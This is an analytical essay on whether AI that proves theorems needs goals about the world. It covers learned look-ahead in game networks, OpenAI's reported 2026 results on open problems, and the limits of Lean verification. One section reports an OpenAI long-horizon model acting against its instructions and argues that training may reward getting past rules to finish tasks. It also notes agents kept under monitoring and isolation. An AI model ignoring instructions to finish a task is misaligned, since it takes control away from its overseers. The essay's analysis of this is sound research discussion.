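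AlphaProof satisfies both definitions. It reliably turns certain Lean statements into proofs, and people can give it a new target by entering another statement. It also represents and compares possibilities in its search tree. So the distinction between the definitions can't show that AlphaProof is not a planner. Ngo's hope that an AI might reason about consequences without being a consequentialist has to rest on where the outcomes lie.

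Yudkowsky's advice to look at the work helps here, though perhaps not in the way he intended. Proving a theorem means getting from one proof state to another, and the obstacles, such as a difficult lemma, don't change in response to what the prover does. Melting the world's GPUs includes getting past people who will try to stop it. If the danger lies in the work, as Yudkowsky held, then proving theorems is far safer work, however powerful the prover is.

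But he worried that training Ngo's solver on one kind of work might produce an engine that could also do another. Looking only at the work can't show whether that has happened, so someone has to examine the engine. AlphaProof's search program is easy to examine because people wrote it, but the network is harder because nobody designed what goes on inside it.

### Look-ahead inside the network

Studies of game-playing networks suggest that switching off the search program wouldn't remove all the planning, because the network itself can look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without its search. They trained a *probe*, a simple model that reads a network's internal activity, to predict the best move two turns later. It was right 92% of the time in positions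 with a single best line of play. They also found that altering the activity on squares that mattered for later moves changed the network's choice of immediate move much more than altering it on other squares. This shows that the network was using information about future moves, not merely containing it.

Thomas Bush and colleagues found something similar in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they studied a network that had learned by reward alone, with no search program and no built-in model of the game. Using probes, they could read from the network's activity the route it planned to take and where it planned to push the boxes. When they changed that activity to represent a different plan, the network often followed the new plan. It also solved more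 puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

So training can build look-ahead into a network even if nobody programs it. In both cases, the researchers found plans about squares, pieces and boxes. This mildly supports Ngo, because the networks learned to plan and their plans stayed within the game. But a probe detects only what researchers train it to detect, and they were looking for game moves. Chess and Sokoban are also weak tests of the view that deeper problems would require broader ways of thinking.

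The evidence is less direct for provers. AlphaProof's network is designed to look ahead in one respect, since its value output predicts how many tactics remain. It also needed far less search as training went on. By the end it could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search, a rate that earlier versions couldn't match with vastly more. Hubert and colleagues take this to mean that the network had learned effective proof strategies. It may have learned to run short searches internally, as the Sokoban network does, or simply to recognise which tactic suits which kind of state, and either could produce the same improvement.

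Provers that write an entire proof before Lean checks any of it have more need to look ahead internally than AlphaProof, which receives the true proof state after each tactic. To choose the tenth tactic well, such a prover has to work out what the first nine have done. Kripner and Straka describe this as combining the choice of steps with a world model, where the "world" is Lean.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained provers of this kind. Such a prover normally learns only whether the whole proof passed. Kim and Yun also gave it a signal for each tactic, so that in a failed proof the steps before the first error scored differently from the error and everything after it. With 64 attempts at each problem, one prover with 7 billion parameters went from solving 56.7% of the MiniF2F test problems to 59.2%. On another benchmark,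 it gained nothing with the same number of attempts.

A network can solve more than half of these problems without seeing a proof state, which suggests that it keeps some track of what its tactics do. The evidence is weaker than it is for chess, because a prover with 64 attempts can make many bad guesses and still succeed, and some of Lean's tactics are powerful enough to finish a goal that the prover has tracked only roughly. Researchers could settle the matter by probing such a network for the proof state after each tactic, altering what they find, and checking whether the next tactic changes to match.

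### Planning without a model of the world

A prover that works "without consequentialist world-modelling" can therefore still plan. AlphaProof plans in its search, and its network may plan too. It also has a model of its surroundings, since it can run Lean to find out what any tactic does. Provers that write whole proofs at once probably contain a rough model of Lean's behaviour.

The phrase "goals about the world" makes sense if it refers to what a system's plans are about. AlphaProof compares only proof states, its actions are all tactics, and its network's input doesn't describe the system's own situation. This claim is about one design, and people can check it by examining the network's inputs and outputs, without knowing what goals the network might have.

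The claim gets weaker as the design changes. A prover built from a general language model contains information about people and computers before it is given any theorem, and only its training and inputs keep that information out of its proofs. If it also has a budget to manage, notes from earlier sessions and the ability to run other programs, its inputs start to describe its own situation too. Someone who wants to prove more theorems has reason to make each of these additions. AlphaProof best fits the phrase "narrow proof-search system", and working alone, it solved none of the open conjectures or the nine Erdős problems.

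## What the systems that solved open problems in 2026 show

AlphaProof solved no open research problem when it worked alone, but other AI systems solved several famous ones in 2026. These were *general-purpose agents*, models that learn from a wide range of human writing and tasks and can use tools to work through many steps. The best-known cases come from OpenAI. These cases bear on whether superhuman mathematics arrived as Ngo imagined, in a machine that had learned only to prove theorems.

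### A counterexample in plane geometry

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. If the spacing shrinks to 1/5, each such point has twelve, because moving 3/5 across and 4/5 up also covers a distance of 1. With finer grids, Erdős got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c > 0. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the exponent for the best arrangement approaches 1 as n grows.

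On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this. According to *Stellar Colosseum*, a paper on a many-agent system for mathematics, a group of mathematicians then simplified the model's argument and checked it themselves. They confirmed that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, credits Will Sawin with an explicit exponent of about 1.014.

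The improvement is tiny for any practical number of points. The number of pairs per point grows like n^0.014, so doubling that number takes about 2 × 10^21 times as many points. But any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture. The best upper bound is still n^(4/3), up to a constant factor, so most of the original question remains open.

Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, called the result "an outstanding achievement" in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Melanie Matchett Wood was more critical in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, pointing out that very similar ideas already existed in the literature and that the model hadn't credited them. Her remark suggests that some of the model's strength came from training on an enormous amount of human mathematics and combining ideas from areas that few people know together.

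The ability doesn't seem to be limited to one company's model either. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave the same problem to a group of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agents without internet access. The agents worked through 15 rounds, each starting with the partial results, objections and failed attempts of the earlier ones. They produced a 22-page draft built on the same number-theoretic structure as OpenAI's solution. However, this test took place after the disproof was public, so the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false.

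### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, treating a fluid as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, an event called a *singularity*. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

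OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They ran it as many agents at once, in groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They gave some groups the claim that fluids always stay smooth, and others the claim that fluids can break down.

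The researchers also posed easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), can develop a singularity. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a better-trained version of the model when one became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

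The group that succeeded had received help of this kind and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, roughly the text of a million books. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million.

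OpenAI's solution shows that a fluid starting at rest can develop a singularity when a smooth external force sets it moving. The official problem allows such a force in the two versions that claim a breakdown, and OpenAI proved both. It is still unknown whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an external force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that the result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules.

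People had also done much of the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build singularities from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, but the forces on the separate layers added up to a force that wasn't smooth. The AI systems had to find a sequence in which the combined force stays smooth. This was hard enough that nobody had managed it, but the systems started much closer to the answer than the problem's age suggests.

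A dispute over credit immediately followed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year with several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of a singularity for the Euler equations with an external force. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work. It said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It acknowledged that the pair had proved the forced Euler result first.

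The dispute also bears on what the agents did by themselves. Even if no data leaked, OpenAI learned from the rumour that such problems had probably become solvable, which is valuable to anyone deciding where to spend millions of dollars. The proof has held up so far. In October a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code and the written paper don't match, but Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

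### Hundreds of manuscripts and two more conjectures

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model. They form 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot that spends longer on each question.

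That average excludes failed attempts. The model produced about one group of results for every eleven problems it attempted. If a failed attempt took as long as a successful one, each group required about 32 hours of such thinking, still far less than the years a mathematician may spend on one problem.

OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the exceptions include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Because OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat the single-prompt claims as unverified until others can run the model and repeat the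 results. His doubt concerns how the model found the proofs. OpenAI separately warned that some of the proofs without a Lean version could contain errors.

On 26 October OpenAI announced more results, including one on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must have the same dimension as the space around it. Mathematicians did not prove this in three dimensions until 2025. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports OpenAI's claim that its models proved a stronger statement, the local smoothing conjecture, in every dimension, and that this settles the Kakeya conjecture too.

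The other result is a disproof of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which computer scientists had used in hundreds of papers. ETH is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", each with three variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets every condition. With n variables there are 2^n choices. ETH says that for some constant c > 0, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. Under ETH, a faster method might reduce the exponent, but the time would still double each time the puzzle grew by a fixed number of variables.

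OpenAI's algorithm takes, apart from a much smaller factor, at most

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c. It shrinks extraordinarily slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables, and it reaches 0.5 only at 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits. (The O conceals a further constant.) The disproof therefore overturns a belief about what is possible in principle without giving anyone a faster program to run. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, adds in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it brings nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman's route.

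The ETH disproof is the better supported of the two. OpenAI checked it in Lean, Anthropic released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof. These simpler proofs are strong evidence because a specialist has to understand why an argument works to simplify it. Fortnow hadn't checked the proof himself but considered the hypothesis "toast". Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate ETH, agreed to lead an outside group that will examine the disproof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three 'major' scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. The group had not given its verdict as of 7 November, as the title of *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) indicates.

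OpenAI also released its models' work on Kakeya so experts could begin studying it. Press accounts of the announcement mention a Lean check only for ETH, so the Kakeya claim is best treated as provisional. OpenAI withheld the proof for another claim about the Yang–Mills problem in physics while a group of physicists reviewed it.

### Whether this is superhuman mathematics

There is a strong case for calling these systems superhuman at finding proofs for well-posed open problems. No mathematician has produced results in so many fields within a few weeks, and specialists had tried for decades to solve some of the problems.

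Long-standing problems aren't always as hard as they look. Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. A system that can try 4,000 problems regardless of their reputation will find many such solutions. This explains some of the October results better than it explains Navier–Stokes, where specialists had made steady progress for years and knew which step was missing.

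The systems were much weaker at explaining their mathematics. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". In another case, a model may not have made clear how much it had found. On 24 November OpenAI published a long preprint about how fast a computer can multiply matrices. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that an intermediate step seemed to answer a different question, open since the early 1970s, about the number of logic gates needed to detect duplicates in a list. OpenAI hadn't mentioned the connection. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, specialists had not yet confirmed the step by early December.

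If it holds, the model proved a major theorem because it needed the theorem for something else. Yudkowsky had described human mathematics this way, as proving smaller results on the way to bigger ones. The example shows this approach working at a high level, although the smaller result was still mathematics.

### What formal checking contributed

Ngo's solver would learn entirely from a proof checker. In OpenAI's results, Lean was mostly used to check a proof after a model had found it. Mathematicians confirmed the unit-distance argument by reading it. For Navier–Stokes, GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version after the other model's agents had finished. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the ETH disproof on 16 October and that the Lean check came the next day.

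OpenAI followed the same order in August, when it announced solutions to ten open problems by an early version of Astra. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that when OpenAI released its results on 6 October, only about a third came with formal proofs, though the company said it would add more.

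While searching, the models seem to have relied largely on their own judgement of whether an argument worked. Long proofs require that judgement to be very accurate. If each step of a 200-step proof has a 1% chance of containing an error the model overlooks, the whole proof has only about a 13% chance of being right. If the chance per step is 0.1%, that rises to about 82%. Agents that criticise each other's work can lower the error rate, and *Stellar Colosseum* passes objections from one round to the next for much the same purpose.

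Lean may still have played a large part during training. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes effort explains in some detail how people organised the agents, but it gives little information about what the model's training rewarded. If OpenAI used Lean to mark millions of practice proofs, the model may have learned to reason carefully from Lean's kernel checks and then applied that skill to arguments in ordinary mathematical language. The agents could also run code during the search.

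Other researchers used formal checking from the start. Epoch AI has a benchmark of open problems in which a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and informal arguments get no credit. AlphaProof Nexus also used Lean throughout its search. Formal checking can therefore guide discovery. But Ngo's argument requires that a machine can get this far by learning only from a proof kernel's feedback, and the most famous results of 2026 don't show that.

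### One agent or ten thousand

How OpenAI ran its models matters because Ngo thought that running a company, unlike doing mathematics, requires motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods. A single agent answering one prompt needs less of all three than a large group of agents working for days.

| Results | Agents | Reported effort | What people did during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
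| Most of the October manuscripts | one | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average | gave one prompt |
| Unforced Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | chose it as an easier problem |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours and 130 billion tokens | moved agents, supplied the Euler solution and passed ideas between groups |

If all its agents had worked for the whole period, the Navier–Stokes group would have used 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about 5,000 for Euler. The group's actual total is probably lower because agents joined along the way.

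If OpenAI's description of the October results is accurate, much of research mathematics fits Drexler's idea of a bounded service. Someone submits a problem, the system works for a few hours, and it returns a manuscript or fails. It doesn't need memory of earlier work or the ability to manage other agents. Of the evidence from 2026, this most favours Ngo's position.

The Navier–Stokes effort looks more like running an organisation, but people did much of the running. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the Euler solution had made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, and they decided to drop the other problems for it. The agents divided up work and exchanged ideas within their groups, which takes some social skill, but they could have done everything in OpenAI's account without wanting the project to succeed or knowing what OpenAI stood to gain.

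OpenAI's October release identifies its internal model as the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, so this comparison is between two ways of using the same model rather than two kinds of mind. Giving a model one prompt and three hours limits what it can do in that session, but doesn't remove anything it has learned about people, computers or long projects.

Sutherland also looked at the prompt OpenAI released for one of its successful proofs. He said most of it served to get the model to put in the effort the problem needed. A system with a strong drive of its own to solve the problem would hardly need such encouragement. Still, a model may put in too little effort for many reasons, and developers can train later models to persist with less encouragement.

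### General training as a confounder

The systems that solved these problems learned from human text, and their developers also trained them to use tools and complete long tasks. They can both do mathematics and act. We would expect this combination if Yudkowsky was right that the abilities behind deep mathematics also work elsewhere. But it would have appeared even if he were wrong, because the developers deliberately trained for both abilities.

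General training is therefore a *confounder*, a factor that could by itself produce the observed combination of mathematical ability and agency. An observation favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more likely under that explanation. A company that sells general-purpose agents would have produced much the same agents, with much the same skill at mathematics, whether or not deep mathematics needs the machinery of an agent. It would have trained its models to act in either case, because customers pay for models that act.

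The success of these models doesn't show whether mathematics requires agency, because nobody tested whether they could still do the mathematics with the agency removed.

The failure of narrow provers to keep up with general models can't settle whether superhuman thinking needs goals about the world. AlphaProof's network is small and was trained on much less material, while OpenAI spent millions of dollars running a far more capable model for a few days. A fair comparison would give a prover trained only on formal mathematics the same resources as a general model. Companies have little reason to pay for this experiment when the general model already proves theorems and can also do profitable work.

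One of Ngo's supporting arguments does lose some force. He had pointed out that AIs much less general than people expected had solved several grand challenges, such as chess. Mathematics looked like a good candidate to be next, but its most famous open problems were solved by some of the most general systems anyone had built. Wood's remark about the unit-distance proof suggests that knowledge of the literature was part of the reason. Reading the literature isn't the same as having goals, but a model that learns mathematics from human writing also learns about humans.

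The results so far fit better with another of Ngo's expectations, that AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. They don't count heavily against Yudkowsky, who had conceded nearly as much when he said he was fine with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. OpenAI also says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout the Navier–Stokes effort, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of what a model would do without those controls.

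### A model that acted against instructions

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that a model built to work on long tasks had acted against its instructions. The incident would bear most directly on this dispute if the same model had also solved one of the open problems. It can't have been the model that solved Navier–Stokes and wrote the October manuscripts, because OpenAI began training that one on 28 August. The dates don't rule out the model that produced the unit-distance disproof, which came two months before the report.

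On Yudkowsky's view, the incident may be a sign that the abilities develop together. A mathematician working on a hard problem has to keep going after many failures, look for a way around each obstacle and remember what the work is for. A model rewarded for these habits in training might not distinguish between a lemma that is hard to prove and a rule that keeps it from finishing a task. Becoming a better mathematician could then make the model harder to control, even if every problem in its training were about numbers.

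The other explanation is that the behaviour came from the rest of the model's training. A general-purpose agent practises on computers, where it can run programs, change files and get past errors. Rewarding it for finishing the task may teach it to ignore an instruction that gets in the way. It has also read many descriptions of people who broke rules to get what they wanted. A prover trained only on Lean would have neither this practice nor these examples, and Lean's tactics would give it no way to disobey anyone.

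The incident fits both readings about equally well, for the same reason that the mathematical results do. Researchers could learn more by saving copies of one model at different stages of training. They could train one copy at length on hard mathematics and another for just as long on computer tasks, then test how often each ignores an instruction that prevents it from finishing a job. If the copy trained on mathematics also became more disobedient, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If only the other copy did, Ngo's separation of the two abilities would look more plausible, at least for a model that already knows a lot about the world.

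## How exact the verification of a formal proof is

The case for a superhuman prover relies on mathematics having a verifier that makes no mistakes. Lean's kernel comes close to that, but people often read more into the words "verified in Lean" than the kernel can establish. A reader might take them to answer any of four questions:

| Question | How people can answer it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
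| Did the kernel accept the proof? | Rebuild the code and run the kernel | A `sorry` remains somewhere in the files |
| Is the kernel sound, and which axioms does the proof use? | Run a second kernel and print the axioms | The kernel has a bug, or an extra axiom assumes the hard part |
| Does the formal statement express what people meant? | Experts read the statement and the definitions behind it | The proof is valid but proves a different theorem |
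| Does the written paper match the formal proof? | Someone compares the two arguments | The theorem is true but the paper's argument is wrong |

A computer can answer the first question and most of the second. The other two need people, or an AI whose judgement people trust.

### Acceptance, axioms and hypotheses

Anyone with the files can check whether the kernel accepts a proof, but someone has to run the check. OpenAI made its Navier–Stokes code public, but *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that, as of 20 September, nobody outside the company seemed to have announced rebuilding it, auditing its axioms and confirming that it states the official problem.

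A bug in the kernel would be more serious than a missing check, because a proof of one false statement can be used to prove anything. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems formalise advanced mathematics, replays every successful proof through a second, independently written kernel called Nanoda. A false theorem could then pass only if the same proof exploited bugs in both kernels, which is much less likely.

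The axioms are also easy to inspect. Lean's three standard ones are *propositional extensionality* (two statements that imply each other count as equal), *choice* (one can pick an element from any nonempty collection) and *quotient soundness* (when a mathematician groups objects as equivalent, they become equal in the new collection). Nearly all mathematicians accept reasoning of this kind.

A list of axioms doesn't include the hypotheses of the theorem. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) sets out a possible route to showing that a fluid can develop a singularity without an external force. Lean has checked every implication in it, with no gaps and only the three standard axioms. But the Lean library doesn't define the Navier–Stokes equations. Its theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and they relate to fluids only through their hypotheses. The paper states this, but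 someone who saw only the list of axioms could easily think that Lean had verified a fact about fluids.

### A trivial proof of a famous conjecture

Pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, are called twin primes. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many of them. If there are, then for every number n there is a twin pair above n. Here is an attempt to state this in Lean, followed by a proof:

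```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) := by
  use 0
  intro h
  exact absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The proof is valid, but it doesn't settle the conjecture. The arrow means "if ... then", so the theorem claims only that there is some number p such that *if* p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof picks p = 0. Zero is never greater than a natural number, so the "if" part is false and the claim holds automatically. The writer should have used `∧` ("and") instead of the arrow, which would have required p to be greater than n.

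The proof contains no `sorry` and no suspicious axiom, and a second kernel would accept it too. Readers would suspect a mistake because nobody expects to settle a famous conjecture in three lines, but a long proof would not raise that suspicion. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning without any typing error. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something else in Lean.

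How much people have to check depends on the theorem. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture ends in a statement about points, distances and a count, which most mathematicians can read in a minute. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had put the whole argument into Lean. Two Lean experts, Kevin Buzzard and Thomas Browning, looked at the code and agreed that it contained the whole argument.

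Even an accurate statement can disappoint people who had another problem in mind. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the versions without an external force.

### The Yang–Mills review

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its Millennium problem, as officially described by Jaffe and Witten in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, is to prove that a quantum version of the theory exists in four dimensions and has a *mass gap*, which means that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy. Jaffe and Witten wrote that mathematicians had no complete example of such a theory, "nor even a precise definition", so anyone who formalises the problem has to decide what counts as a quantum Yang–Mills theory before proving that one exists.

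Such decisions matter even for much simpler theories. In *Formalization of QFT?*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, discusses a Lean project on the free scalar field, a quantum field whose particles don't interact. The project used one of two similar definitions of a quantum field theory. Woit suspected the other would have made the proof too easy.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory and some related theories. According to the company's account, quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a model finished the written proof on 9 September and the Lean version followed on 16 October. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI left the release of the material to an outside group. The group was a committee of five physicists: David Gross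 (chair), Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the Yang–Mills problem.

On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in Lean were standard, and whether the Lean version agreed with the written one. The committee did not try to referee the whole proof. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint, they published the Lean code, about a million lines, but held back the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand". Without the kernel, it would have been hard for experts to justify vouching for a theorem whose proof they had not followed.

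In its fourth statement, issued under the same title on 25 November, the committee disclosed that its review had found OpenAI's formal theorem at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). A theorem can be too weak in this way if it proves that some quantum field theory exists without tying it closely enough to the Yang–Mills equations. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

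The kernel had accepted a proof of about a million lines whose final theorem didn't quite establish what OpenAI had announced. Nobody could have found this by running the kernel again. The review also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work it built on, which is something a proof checker doesn't test for. Mint traces the approach to techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

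The committee used these findings to defend its decision to hold the material back briefly so that people would receive it with an account of what it established. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had wanted it released immediately. On 25 November the committee published everything it still had, marked as unassessed, and said it would not delay further releases until physicists had agreed on a policy.

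### What counts as existence

Woit objected that OpenAI had not solved even the first half of the Millennium problem. He pointed out that the official description excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution, unless other techniques also establish properties of the theory, such as the mass gap and the axioms. In his view, OpenAI had proved this excluded kind of existence.

A common way to construct a quantum field theory is to replace space-time with a grid and then make the grid finer. A compactness argument shows that the approximations stay within bounds, so some sequence of them must approach a limit. But the limit may lack properties that every approximation had. The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all positive, but they approach 0. Similarly, every approximation might describe particles that interact while the limit describes particles that don't. The official problem asks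 for a "non-trivial" theory, so proving that a limit exists isn't enough.

The committee's statement of 25 November did not answer this objection directly. Mint reports that, in the committee's judgement, the model had cleared the first half of the problem. Jaffe's membership gives that judgement some weight, since he knew the official wording as well as anyone. But a theory might pass tests showing that it is Yang–Mills theory without meeting the conditions of the prize. Whether Woit is right depends on whether the committee's tests established enough about the limit or only tied it to the right equations. Settling this requires comparing the formal conditions with the official ones.

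After the release, Woit repeated in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the claim to have solved half the problem was untrue. He also said the committee's assessments mainly checked that the Lean code agreed with the written claims. He was harsher about OpenAI's claim to have constructed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of known particles. The construction has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass. This complaint is about the press release, which would be just as misleading if the Lean code were all correct.

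Edward Witten, who wrote the official description with Jaffe, was more positive. He told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", though he didn't expect it to change how physicists work. He thought a proof of the mass gap was probably still far off.

### A paper that differs from its formal proof

Lean's guarantee applies to a theorem and not to the paper that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. When they asked Astra to translate this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation would have concluded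 that the original argument was sound.

The same study, published on 6 October, found two clear mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of a function to control m derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Both arguments add up infinitely many waves in two dimensions. At frequency k, the paper's terms shrink like 1/k³ and Lean's like 1/k⁴. Both sums are finite, because any rate clearly faster than 1/k² is enough, but Lean's faster rate requires an extra derivative. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker and doesn't prove the one in the paper.

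The other mismatch is in the bound on how pressure affects the difference between two flows. The paper's bound depends on the size of that difference, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply the difference changes from place to place. The Lean proof uses a different argument, based on an easier fact than the published theorem the paper relies on.

None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it is. The extra derivative may well be harmless, since the functions in that lemma are smooth and have as many derivatives as needed. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. If so, the kernel has checked one, and mathematicians still have to referee the other, the one written for them to read. Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that AI companies are doing only one part of the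 job.

The mismatch comes from how AI systems formalise proofs. The system drafts a Lean proof with the paper as a guide, runs the kernel, and revises the draft until the kernel accepts it. It can still succeed if it repairs an error or switches to another argument. If the paper's argument is wrong, a faithful translation can't pass, so the system can succeed only by departing from the paper. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because someone then has to check that translation.

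Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can do that in every case. But their result covers every possible text, including very contrived ones, so it has little bearing on an ordinary paper. Provers are useful even though no program can decide every mathematical statement. In the same study, when the researchers asked Astra about each of the two passages they suspected, it described the mismatch in under four minutes. People had to choose the passages and check its answers, but comparing a paper with its formal proof may soon take much less work.

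### Wrong statements and loopholes

It is hard to measure how often AI systems formalise statements wrongly, because an expert has to judge each formalisation. FormalAlign is a trained model that scores how well a formal statement matches its source. It may save reviewers time, but a high score doesn't establish that the two statements mean the same thing.

AutoformBench avoids the problem by having mathematicians write the statements. They translated 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources into Lean, a second expert reviewed each one, and the AI systems had to supply only the proofs. Astra proved 281 of them, or 82%. It failed to find proofs for the rest, so the 18% failure rate doesn't measure how often it misunderstands a statement.

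In another of the benchmark's results, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, proved 43 or 44 of a smaller set of 72 problems when it could run Lean and correct its mistakes, but only 4 when it could edit files without running Lean. Most of the difference came from the kernel's feedback. When an AI writes a statement, it has no comparable program to check whether the statement means what someone intended.

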